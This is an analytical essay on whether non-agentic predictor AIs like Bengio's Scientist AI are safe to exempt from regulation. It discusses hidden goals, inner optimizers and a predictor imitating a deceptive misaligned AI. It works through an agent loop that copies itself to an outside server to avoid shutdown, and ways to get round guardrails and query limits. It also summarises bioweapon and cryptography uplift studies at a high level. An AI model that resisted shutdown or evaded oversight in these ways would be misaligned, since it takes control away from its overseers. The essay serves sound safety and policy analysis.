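A goal might also enter through the theories that the system uses to explain its data. Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to make this unlikely, because it halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. If two theories explain the data equally well, but one also contains 10 bits of instructions for pursuing a hidden aim, those bits cut its weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A detailed plan would need far more than 10 bits, and even 20 would cut the weight about a million-fold. The instructions would probably also make the theory's predictions worse, which would reduce its weight further.

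They add that a network with limited compute has none to spare for planning a takeover, since doing so would make its predictions less precise. This argument weakens as developers add compute, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that more compute makes the system safer. They say that the threat needs more research.

The penalty on long theories also applies only to what the system writes down as a theory. Training might accidentally create a goal-seeking process inside the network, which researchers call an *inner optimizer*, even if no theory mentions it. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process must either show up in the system's ordinary-language explanations, where people could find it, or distort many safety-related answers in a coordinated way. Coordinated distortion, they argue, would make the system one of the rare dangerous predictors that the theorem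 covers. They admit that a network could hold beliefs that it can't put into words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of uncovering those beliefs.

Researchers call that problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. Suppose a model only predicts what a security camera will show, and it expects a thief to steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera. It will correctly predict a picture of a diamond, and anyone who relies on the picture will think the diamond is safe. The summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* claims only that Scientist AI won't lie, and allows that it may withhold knowledge. That may not be enough for a guardrail, since a system that knows about a danger and doesn't report it would let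 the danger through.

### Predicting what a misaligned AI would write

Hubinger and colleagues raise a problem that could affect even a predictor with no hidden goals. They treat a large language model as a system that predicts observations of the world, mostly in the form of text. The model takes a prompt as evidence that some text exists and infers what kind of world would contain it. In their example, a model is given the observation that Hubinger is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it might infer that he is going home to his family. From the same prompt, a better-informed model, with data showing that he grew up there, might infer a much worse world in which there has been an earthquake.

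Now suppose that somebody prompts a model for a research paper far better than any human has written. The model has to consider who could have written it. Say that it expects 1% of future papers to come from a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its users, and the rest from humans. For a paper of ordinary quality, it will put the chance of AI authorship at about 1%. But if only one human paper in a million reaches the quality requested, compared with one AI paper in a thousand, the chance rises to about 91%:

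(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.91

An accurate predictor would then usually write what the misaligned AI would have written, including any errors the AI would have planted to mislead readers. The resulting paper would be deceptive even though the predictor does not intend to deceive anyone.

Hubinger and colleagues propose choosing prompts that make the text a model predicts likely to have a human author. A user could describe a particular researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. Hubinger and colleagues are fairly optimistic about predictors, and think training a model to predict is the easiest way they know of to avoid hidden goals. But they recommend the approach only for human-level and "slightly superhuman" capabilities. In their view, the risk depends on both what people ask for and how capable the model is, so the same model might be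 safe for an ordinary task but unsafe for an extraordinary one. A ceiling based on tests of the model would address the risk from what people ask for only indirectly.

Scientist AI avoids part of the problem because users normally ask it whether a statement is true, regardless of who might have written it. It labels claims and facts differently, which is meant to keep the question of truth separate from the question of authorship. However, Bengio and colleagues say that a good Scientist AI could in principle also predict the next word of a text, as language models do. A user who asked it to continue an imaginary paper would face the same problem.

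A chemist who wants a new drug needs a candidate before the system can estimate whether it works, and for superhuman science the candidate would often have to come from an AI. The 2026 paper allows the scaffolding to take proposals from an untrusted agent and have the predictor check them. The predictor would then act as a guardrail and would have to be at least as capable as the agent.

### The chess classifier

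Critics of the 2025 paper have objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. By Bengio and colleagues' test, a chess program has a goal and an accurate classifier doesn't. But a developer could train a network to classify chess moves by quality. If somebody then plays whichever move it rates highest, the classifier has become a chess player, even though the network is the same and only the name for its outputs has changed.

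Defenders reply that agents arrive at their answers differently from oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so it has to take into account what people will do with them. An oracle gives its best estimate of the true answer, whatever people do next. Suppose a system ranks the possible moves in a game, and a user announces that he will always play the move listed second. An agent with the goal of making him win would list the best move second, while an oracle would still list it first, even though he would then lose more games. Self-fulfilling forecasts are an exception, because the correct forecast depends on how people respond.

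The reply seems right about motives, since an honest classifier won't resist a user who ignores its advice or switches it off. But the reply doesn't answer the point about use. A person who always plays the move the classifier rates highest plays as well as a strong agent. Similarly, someone who asks an oracle what code to put in a robot, and then installs the code unread, may release a powerful agent even though the oracle has no goals.

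Both sides of the exchange accepted that agency comes in degrees. A system that developers train for years on a company's share price, with constant feedback from the market, is almost certain to become an agent if it performs well. Today's language models learn from shorter tasks and have less contact with the outside world, and a predictor trained on fixed data is even further from agency. One participant pointed out that if agency makes learning more efficient, a predictor may need more compute than an agent to become equally good at curing cancer, and the extra compute may bring back some of the agency that the training method avoided. Nobody has measured whether this effect is large enough to matter.

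### What the argument leaves out

Even if every assumption holds, the 2026 argument covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes among the things the argument does not cover. Bengio and colleagues also exclude attacks through cleverly written queries and data chosen to steer the system's conclusions. They leave open whether several interacting predictors would be as safe as one.

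Honest mistakes matter because the theorem measures danger using P, which is based only on the data. If a new compound is toxic but no experiment has yet shown it, P may rate the compound as harmless. A perfect predictor would give the same rating, and the guardrail would release the answer. More compute doesn't correct this kind of mistake, because it brings the predictor closer to P without adding to the data behind P.

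The authors also leave out agents built on top of the predictor, and note that a whole system may be agentic even when its predictor is not. LawZero says that agentic extensions of the predictor are now one of its research directions.

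## How a predictor is turned into an agent, and why its capability matters

Someone can turn a predictor into an agent without changing the predictor, by writing software that acts on its answers. They can also train it further until it chooses actions itself. Either way, the danger the agent poses depends partly on how capable the law allowed the predictor to become.

### The loop

Suppose the chemist's employer writes a program around the science predictor. The program contains a goal, which is just a line of text: find a compound that blocks this enzyme at a dose patients can tolerate. An ordinary chatbot proposes some actions, such as buying a compound or running a test. The program asks the predictor how likely the goal is if it takes each of them, carries out the best one, adds the result to its description of the situation and starts again. At each step it chooses the action a that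 maximises

P(goal achieved | situation, a)

The predictor still only returns probabilities. It needs no memory or preferences of its own, because the program stores the record and the goal. Anyone who edits the goal, which is a line of text, gets a different agent with the same knowledge.

Bengio and colleagues themselves warned in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and having outside software carry out the answers. Feeding new observations back in could also make the combined system aware of its own situation. They designed the predictor to start afresh with each query partly to prevent this, but a program can get around that by pasting the history into every query.

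The essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further and says that enough intelligence can lead to the other two pillars of agency "trivially". That seems about right when a user wants an agent, but it is less convincing when nobody does, since somebody has to write the loop. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one defender stressed that developers are in a much better position if they can choose not to add scaffolding than if they train a system on real-world outcomes from the start.

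Once somebody has added the loop, some of the dangers of agentic AI come back. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of finding the drug at 80% if the program carries on as planned, and at 83% if the program first copies itself to a server its owner doesn't control, because then nobody can switch it off halfway through. Even if both estimates are accurate, the program chooses the second option. It then behaves much like a system that wants to survive, though nothing in it has that wish. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for action plans could bring back *instrumental goals*, meaning aims that are useful for almost any other aim, even if nobody trained the system with rewards.

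The defender on LessWrong thought a loop could easily produce dangerous agency, but was much less worried about asking an oracle for a plan, which a person can at least read before acting on it.

### How errors add up over a long plan

If the drug project takes 200 steps and the program considers 50 candidate actions at each, it makes 10,000 queries. At one query per second, that would take less than three hours, not counting the laboratory work, so the number of queries is not much of an obstacle.

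Accuracy matters more. If each step of a 200-step plan succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the project, the plan succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 200 steps | Longest plan with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 13% | about 69 steps |
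| 99.9% | 82% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 98% | about 6,900 steps |

Making errors ten times rarer allows plans about ten times as long. The difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy would look tiny on a test of single questions, but here it separates an agent that usually fails from one that usually succeeds, with the same software around it. A ceiling that kept the predictor at 99% would therefore limit the agent too, even if regulators never found out about the loop.

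How tightly a ceiling on the predictor's capability would limit the agent depends on whether the agent can recover from mistakes. If each step has a 99% chance of success, and the program can notice a failure and retry once with the same independent chance, the success rate per step rises to 99.99% and a 200-step plan works 98% of the time. In programming, where an agent can run its code and fix what breaks, a ceiling might achieve little. It would matter more for a task like a break-in where the first wrong move sets off an alarm.

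The agent also depends on whatever proposes the actions, since the predictor can only choose among the candidates it receives. If 5% of proposals would work, a batch of 50 has about a 92% chance of containing at least one good proposal, so even an agent with a perfect predictor would get stuck about once every dozen steps. Raising that chance to 99.9% would require about 13% of proposals to work. People converting a superhuman predictor into an agent would therefore need a fairly good proposer too, although existing chatbots could often serve as one.

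Choosing the highest estimate also favours actions that the predictor overrates. Suppose all 50 candidates have a 50% chance of success and the predictor's estimates are typically off by five percentage points. The highest estimate will then average about 61%. A more accurate predictor would overrate the chosen action by less, so an agent built on it would pursue its goal more reliably. This would help someone with a harmful goal as much as someone trying to develop a drug.

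### What scaffolding has added in practice

Researchers can measure the effect of scaffolding by testing the same model with and without it. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known set of visual puzzles, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of them on its own. The model solved 54% when software from the company Poetiq had it repeatedly check and revise its answers, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31.

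An older result shows a larger jump for work that involves actions. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on real bugs in published software. The model fixed 1.3% of them when it received some relevant files and had to answer in one go, and 12.5% when it could open files, edit them and run the code in a loop. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) surveyed improvements of this sort, including fine-tuning and better prompts. Most of them raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

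None of these experiments used a pure predictor like Scientist AI, so the gain from wrapping one in a loop could be larger or smaller. The experiments still suggest that a regulator who tests only the bare model will underestimate what people can make it do.

Scaffolding may also fail if a predictor knows a lot of science but little about carrying out practical tasks. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, recalled that models once knew a lot but struggled to navigate a web page, and that they needed a lot of extra training to become useful agents. Bengio replied that Scientist AI could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It would learn to predict what happens when a button is clicked, without being rewarded for clicking the right one.

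If that works, the choice of training data affects how easily people can turn a predictor into an agent. A predictor trained on millions of these records would probably make a much better agent than one trained only on scientific papers, yet both would pass a test for non-agency.

### Conversion by further training

The second route changes the predictor itself through *reinforcement learning*, in which a developer lets a model attempt tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Fornasiere and colleagues list reinforcement learning, scaffolding, and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) as easy ways to give a language model goals. LawZero's safety argument also relies on the condition that training ignores the consequences of the system's answers, and rewarding a predictor for what happens in the world would violate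 it.

The usual evidence that this is cheap comes from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. That $294,000 is consistent with DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports that the company used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train a first version and about 80 hours to train R1 itself, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. The total is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, which works out to $2 per chip-hour.

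On these numbers, the extra training cost about 5% as much as the base model. The share could be much smaller, because estimates for the base model run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. But the chip-hours already account for the full $294,000, so that price seems to leave out the experiments DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model.

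R1 is only partial evidence about agents, because DeepSeek trained it mainly to reason through problems. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a case closer to converting a predictor into an agent. Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to search for information as an agent, using about 240 chip-hours of training on examples and 1,536 of reinforcement learning. That would cost about $4,400 at $2.49 per hour, the H100 rental price that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses in its own estimates.

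The leading developers spend far more. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, the first and traditionally most expensive stage of building a model. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that training its V3.2 model after pretraining had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining itself, at least double the share for R1.

A small group could afford to turn a capable model into some kind of agent, but making one of the best agents is expensive. It may require a cluster large enough for inspectors to notice, which gives a regime some chance of enforcing a ban on converting predictors into agents.

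How reassuring this is depends on what the expensive training adds. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* argues in its subtitle that reinforcement learning is "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". On that view, it mainly gets a model to choose better among things it could already do. A few thousand dollars of training might then bring out most of what a superhuman predictor knows, and the predictor's capability would largely determine the agent's. But xAI and others spend enough on reinforcement learning to suggest that they expect it to add more. If they are right, a converted predictor would remain well behind the best agents until someone paid for the rest of the training.

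Scientist AI's predictor returns probabilities and doesn't write plans, so a developer who wanted an agent could train a separate network to propose actions, using the predictor's scores as rewards. In a related warning, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an action-choosing network trained separately from its guardrail may learn to find proposals that the guardrail wrongly accepts, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's rules. Agents that outsiders make this way could therefore be less safe than one LawZero designed itself.

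LawZero may also save money by starting from an existing language model and retraining it as a predictor. Bengio said this would be much cheaper than training from scratch but would lose the mathematical guarantee. A short training run might also be enough to turn such a predictor back into a chatbot.

### The pressure to convert

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation now called MIRI for overlooking what he called "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to a driver, who may ignore it. A tool would calculate which action best achieves some aim and summarise the calculation for a person. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action. On Karnofsky's description, the two differ only in this last step of carrying out the action,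 which the loop automates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied the same year that people can judge a driving route but not a superhuman plan with consequences all over the world. A useful summary of such a plan would have to mention the side effects its reader cares about. Building a system that could reliably identify those effects would already be a large part of building a safe agent.

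In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen made the economic argument that agents would outcompete tools because a person who has to approve every action slows the work down. If the chemist spends ten minutes approving each of the 200 steps, her approvals take more than 33 hours, while the predictor's calculations take under three. A rival who skips the approvals will normally finish first.

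Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose actions can also choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. Developers who kept their systems passive would lose both speed and knowledge.

Wiblin put a version of this second argument to Bengio in 2026. Bengio answered that a good predictor can estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, so scientists can use it to choose what to try next. He also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model trained with the same data and compute, because it learns causal relationships, which hold up better when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, because if that were true, companies would presumably be investing in the approach. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps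 the companies focused on small changes to their current methods.

Even if Bengio is right about learning, he has no answer to the delay caused by waiting for a person's approval. Better predictors might increase the pressure to build agents, because the agent a company gives up by keeping a person in charge would be better. Bengio accepts that agents are what the world is "demanding and building", and has changed his plans accordingly.

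### LawZero's own plan for an agent

In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio already said that non-agentic AI might be a path towards safe agents. A year later he told 80,000 Hours that he had focused too much on the non-agentic side when presenting his work. He said LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of safety guarantees.

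He starts with the loop described above and adds a limit on the chance of harm. One network estimates both how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. In the earlier example, copying the program to an outside server raised the chance of finding the drug from 80% to 83%. If the network also estimated a 6% chance of harm, and the limit was 1%, the software would reject that action and carry on with the original plan.

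An outsider could add the same check to a loop. Bengio wants to add joint training, so that the part that chooses actions never learns to exploit cases where the harm estimate is unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the software would reject actions when that reliability was low. He thinks this can make the agent astronomically unlikely to reach a "challenging and harmful" goal of its own accord, meaning a goal that a network with random settings could reach only by incredible luck.

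He hasn't published a proof of this for agents, and the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives one reason why it doesn't automatically extend to them. The guardrail compares giving an answer with withholding it, and assumes that withholding is safe. An agent that is heating a chemical reaction can't safely just stop, so it needs a cautious fallback action, and somebody has to make sure that the fallback is safe too.

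Bengio expects the agent to need about as much compute as the best existing models, and says that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. LawZero can't afford this, so companies, governments or donors would have to pay. The organisation that designed the system might then not decide how people use it.

An exemption based on non-agency would cover LawZero's guardrail but not the next product on its list. If a government trusted the guarantee for agents, it would have little reason to ban them for being agents, and might prefer a law based on how well a developer has shown its system to be safe. If it didn't trust the guarantee, it would have to exempt a predictor knowing that the predictor's designers see it as the core of an agent.

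*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* (2026) points out that no theorem about training a predictor can show that nobody will add scaffolding later, so preventing that is a job for whoever governs the system. The post, which LessWrong automatically rejected under its ban on text written with language models, supports this by quoting Fornasiere and colleagues on how easily scaffolding supplies goals. In their text, the quoted passage refers to language models, not Scientist AI, but the mistake barely weakens the argument because a loop can give Scientist AI a goal too.

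Lawmakers could respond by exempting a use instead of a system. A company could then own a predictor of any capability as long as the company didn't run it in a loop. But the law couldn't ban all scaffolding, because Scientist AI needs some to run its guardrail. The law would have to distinguish software that withholds answers from software that carries them out. Inspectors would also have to find programs that a competent programmer could write in an afternoon.

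### Guardrails, hosted access and query limits

Supporters of the exemption can reply that developers don't have to hand a predictor to people who would turn it into an agent. Developers can put a guardrail in front of it, keep it on their own servers and limit how many questions each user may ask.

A guardrail would check every query the loop sends, but many would look harmless on their own, such as a query about how likely a supplier is to answer a certain email. The 2026 paper allows the guardrail to take earlier queries into account, and suggests giving the whole series of answers a fixed risk budget. If the operator accepts a total risk of 1% over 10,000 answers, each answer can add about one in a million on average, and a risk that small is hard to estimate reliably. Users could also hide the pattern by spreading their queries over several accounts. And because a guardrail checks for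 harm, not agency, it would let through an illegal agent with a harmless goal.

With *hosted access*, users send their questions over the internet and never receive a copy of the predictor. They can't train it further unless the operator lets them, and the operator can look for signs of a loop, such as 50 questions that differ only in the proposed action. But honest research can look the same. A chemist who screens 10,000 compounds also sends 10,000 nearly identical queries, so the operator would need to know what she does with the answers. Hosting also doesn't stop the operator, or a government with power over it, from building the agent.

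Query limits slow the loop. With 1,000 queries a day, the 200-step plan takes ten days. The program could finish in one day by considering only five candidates per step, but if 13% of the proposals work, a batch of five contains a good one only about half the time. A patient user might instead save the answers and train their own predictor on them, a method called distillation. In a year, they would have 365,000 examples. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also rule out most large-scale screening by honest chemists.

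These protections depend on an operator who controls the predictor. If a developer releases the *open weights*, meaning the trained network, anyone can run it without a guardrail or query limit and train it however they like. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself". A thief who copied the weights from a company's servers could do the same.

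Releasing weights is also practically irreversible. According to Scientific American, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by the time its training cost became public. If R1 had been an exempt predictor, a regulator who later decided that it was too easy to turn into an agent could have stopped DeepSeek from distributing it, but could not have recalled the copies. The last reliable way to limit the agents that people make from an open-weight predictor is to limit its capability before release.

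## Harm done through answers alone: misuse of a non-agentic system

A person who wants to do harm may not need to turn a predictor into an agent. They already have a goal and the ability to act, and may lack only knowledge. Suppose someone else at the chemist's company is looking for a poison. He enters the claim that people can tolerate a certain compound at a low dose, and the science predictor gives the claim a 1% probability. The same result that would lead the chemist to drop the compound would give the poisoner a reason to order it.

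The predictor is honest and has no goal in either case. Its designers, Bengio and colleagues, proposed Scientist AI as a way to prevent accidental loss of control, and they say that preventing misuse will take further measures. One of their examples of a dangerous query is how to build a new weapon.

In his chapter for Keep The Future Human, Aguirre makes a similar argument about tools. A rich person with bad intentions could already try to hire chemists to design a weapon, but would have trouble persuading them to do something so clearly illegal. A capable tool offers the same expertise without anyone who might refuse or call the police.

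He also counts personalized persuasion as a significant threat from tools. A campaign that wanted to stop people from voting could have an ordinary chatbot write a thousand false messages, then ask an honest predictor how likely each one is to convince a particular voter and get an accurate ranking.

A system's lack of agency gives some protection against misuse, because the person has to do all the work that an agent would have done. But it gives little protection if missing knowledge was the only thing stopping them.

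### Measuring uplift

Researchers call this kind of help *uplift*, meaning how much a system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other means available. As a ratio, it is

uplift = P(success with the system) / P(success with other available means)

The comparison with internet access alone is essential because a system may only repeat what a search engine would have found. If 6% of people succeed with the system and 6% succeed with the internet alone, the uplift is 1, even if the answers look alarming. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

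A badly chosen baseline can also hide a risk. If a regulator compares each new predictor only with the previous one, ten releases that each raise the chance of success by 30% will all look modest, even though together they multiply it by almost 14.

How much an answer helps also depends on what else the project lacks. As a rough model, suppose that a project succeeds only if somebody gets the knowledge right (K), obtains the materials (M) and carries out the work (W), and that the three are independent:

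P(success) = K × M × W

An amateur might have a 10% chance of getting the knowledge he needs, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of doing the work successfully, or 0.1% overall. A perfect predictor would raise the first chance to 100% and the total to 1%. Better answers couldn't help him further unless they also helped with the materials or the work. A state laboratory with the same gap in its knowledge, but a 90% chance on each of the other two, would go from about 8% to 81%. Both totals rise tenfold, but the laboratory gains about 73 percentage points and the amateur gains 0.9. Amateurs still matter because there are so many of them. If a thousand tried, the expected number of successes would rise from one to ten.

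### Trials with novices

Early studies found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

Those studies tested plans and answers, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people's work in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading chatbots of summer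 2025 with their safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers calculated that a trial with completion rates this low had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, people with AI were also more likely to complete the step.

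AI makes much more difference when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which novices worked through eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models to their full potential.

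Chatbots already seem able to supply much of the knowledge but not much of the skill. Some of the failures in the laboratory also came from bad answers. In a DNA assembly task, the chatbots often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI sent in their first requests sooner, but they asked for the right materials about as often as people without it. A novice can't easily tell which suggestions to ignore, and a calibrated predictor would help by estimating how likely each answer is to be right.

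Better answers may not overcome every obstacle to laboratory work. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone else. Heavier chatbot users were no more likely to succeed at the one task for which the researchers could check this.

It is hard to say how much uplift in a trial would translate into actual attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and recommends piloting studies of experts now.

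### Experts and well-equipped groups

Experts may matter more than novices, because they already have skill and often materials. Chan and colleagues expect states to get less relative uplift than others, because states can already do so much, but think even a modest improvement for a state could matter more in absolute terms.

The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions on how to solve problems that come up in specialised laboratory work. The best-performing model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on such questions in early 2025. A model only has to answer the questions, which requires no agency, so a predictor could take the test too. Chan and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through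 a whole experiment.

Developers also run their own tests before releasing a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

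The next version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model to work on a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an exercise with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often made errors of judgment, such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant, and Anthropic described it as poorly calibrated about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

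Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he doubts that this kind of test will catch the crucial step in advance. The failure the graders found, poor calibration, should also worry supporters of an uncapped exemption, because calibration is what LawZero most wants to improve. If LawZero succeeds, Scientist AI could lack one of the main weaknesses that now keep other models below the higher threshold, without being an agent.

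All this evidence comes from chatbots and agents, so it doesn't show exactly how much a predictor would help. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that people using the model as an agent had the highest average score in a virology trial. A predictor with the same knowledge would probably help somewhat less. The same summary suggests that errors become rarer as models improve, since participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6.

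Skilled people have already tried to misuse these systems. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Those blocked included state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). Evaluators would learn little about users like these from a test that measured only uplift to novices.

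### Models that design biology

Other models work only with proteins, DNA or molecules. They include protein structure predictors such as AlphaFold and models that generate new sequences. Because these models are narrow and non-agentic, most existing proposals would allow them, and a cap on general capability might not apply to them.

Chan and colleagues describe a case from chemistry that resembles the poisoner's. A drug discovery model normally used its toxicity predictions to search for molecules with low toxicity. When researchers reversed that objective, it used the same predictions to list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours, some of them known agents and others new.

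In 2025, researchers used the models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete phage genomes, and sixteen of the resulting phages were viable when tested. These phages were not a threat to people, and a later study found that Evo 2's viable designs were fairly close to known phages. Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. A dangerous one would also need other traits, such as the ability to spread between people and evade their immune systems.

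Evo 2's developers tried to limit its knowledge by leaving viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 harmful human viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity. Anyone with the model's weights and the excluded virus data could try the same.

A model can sometimes reconstruct withheld information without further training. ESM3's developers also removed sensitive sequences from the protein model's training data, but testers got it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts. The model had presumably learned enough from the remaining proteins to fill in the gaps. If so, leaving out data will work less well as models get better at inference, and a superhuman science predictor would be very good at inference.

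Chatbots can refuse a request, but a model that only reads and writes biological sequences cannot tell what its user intends, so the safeguards have to come from outside the model. For example, when somebody orders the DNA for a design, commercial suppliers compare the order with lists of known hazards. In 2025, researchers showed that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern in ways that screening software did not reliably detect. They reported the problem responsibly, and revised software caught considerably more of the designs. In a separate evaluation of four screening systems, researchers found that some recently updated ones could detect proteins of concern, but warned that better AI design would soon require more robust screening.

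Many of these design tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Among the 57 leading tools it examined in detail, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. An exemption for non-agentic systems would leave developers free to release better versions unless another rule stopped them.

### A finding that is itself a hazard

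A mathematical discovery may need only a computer to do harm, whereas a biological design has to be made first. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

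The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

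The episode is evidence that an AI system's output can be dangerous before any person or machine has acted on it. The models behind these discoveries were not restricted predictors, so the episode does not support or undermine the claim that LawZero's design is safe.

A predictor with the same mathematical ability would create the same problem. Suppose someone who wants to break a cipher asks how likely it is that a practical attack exists, and the predictor answers 98%. He still doesn't have the attack, but he now knows it is worth hiring mathematicians to look for one, and they can ask the predictor which of their ideas are promising. A bank's security team would ask the same first question to find out whether it needed a different cipher, so a guardrail that checked only the question couldn't distinguish the team from the attacker.

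### Whether skill and materials will remain obstacles

Supporters of an uncapped exemption can reply that an attacker needs more than knowledge. The Active Site trial supports this for novices in biology, but someone attacking a cipher faces few physical obstacles.

Even in biology, lack of skill will probably become less of an obstacle as predictors improve. A more capable system could recognise from a description that an experiment is failing and suggest the most likely cause. According to an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, earlier studies exaggerated the need for hands-on skill, and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Machines can also do some of the physical work. In three laboratory tests, programs written by an OpenAI model correctly directed a robot to assemble DNA. Someone with access to such a robot could have a chatbot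 write several programs and a predictor choose the best.

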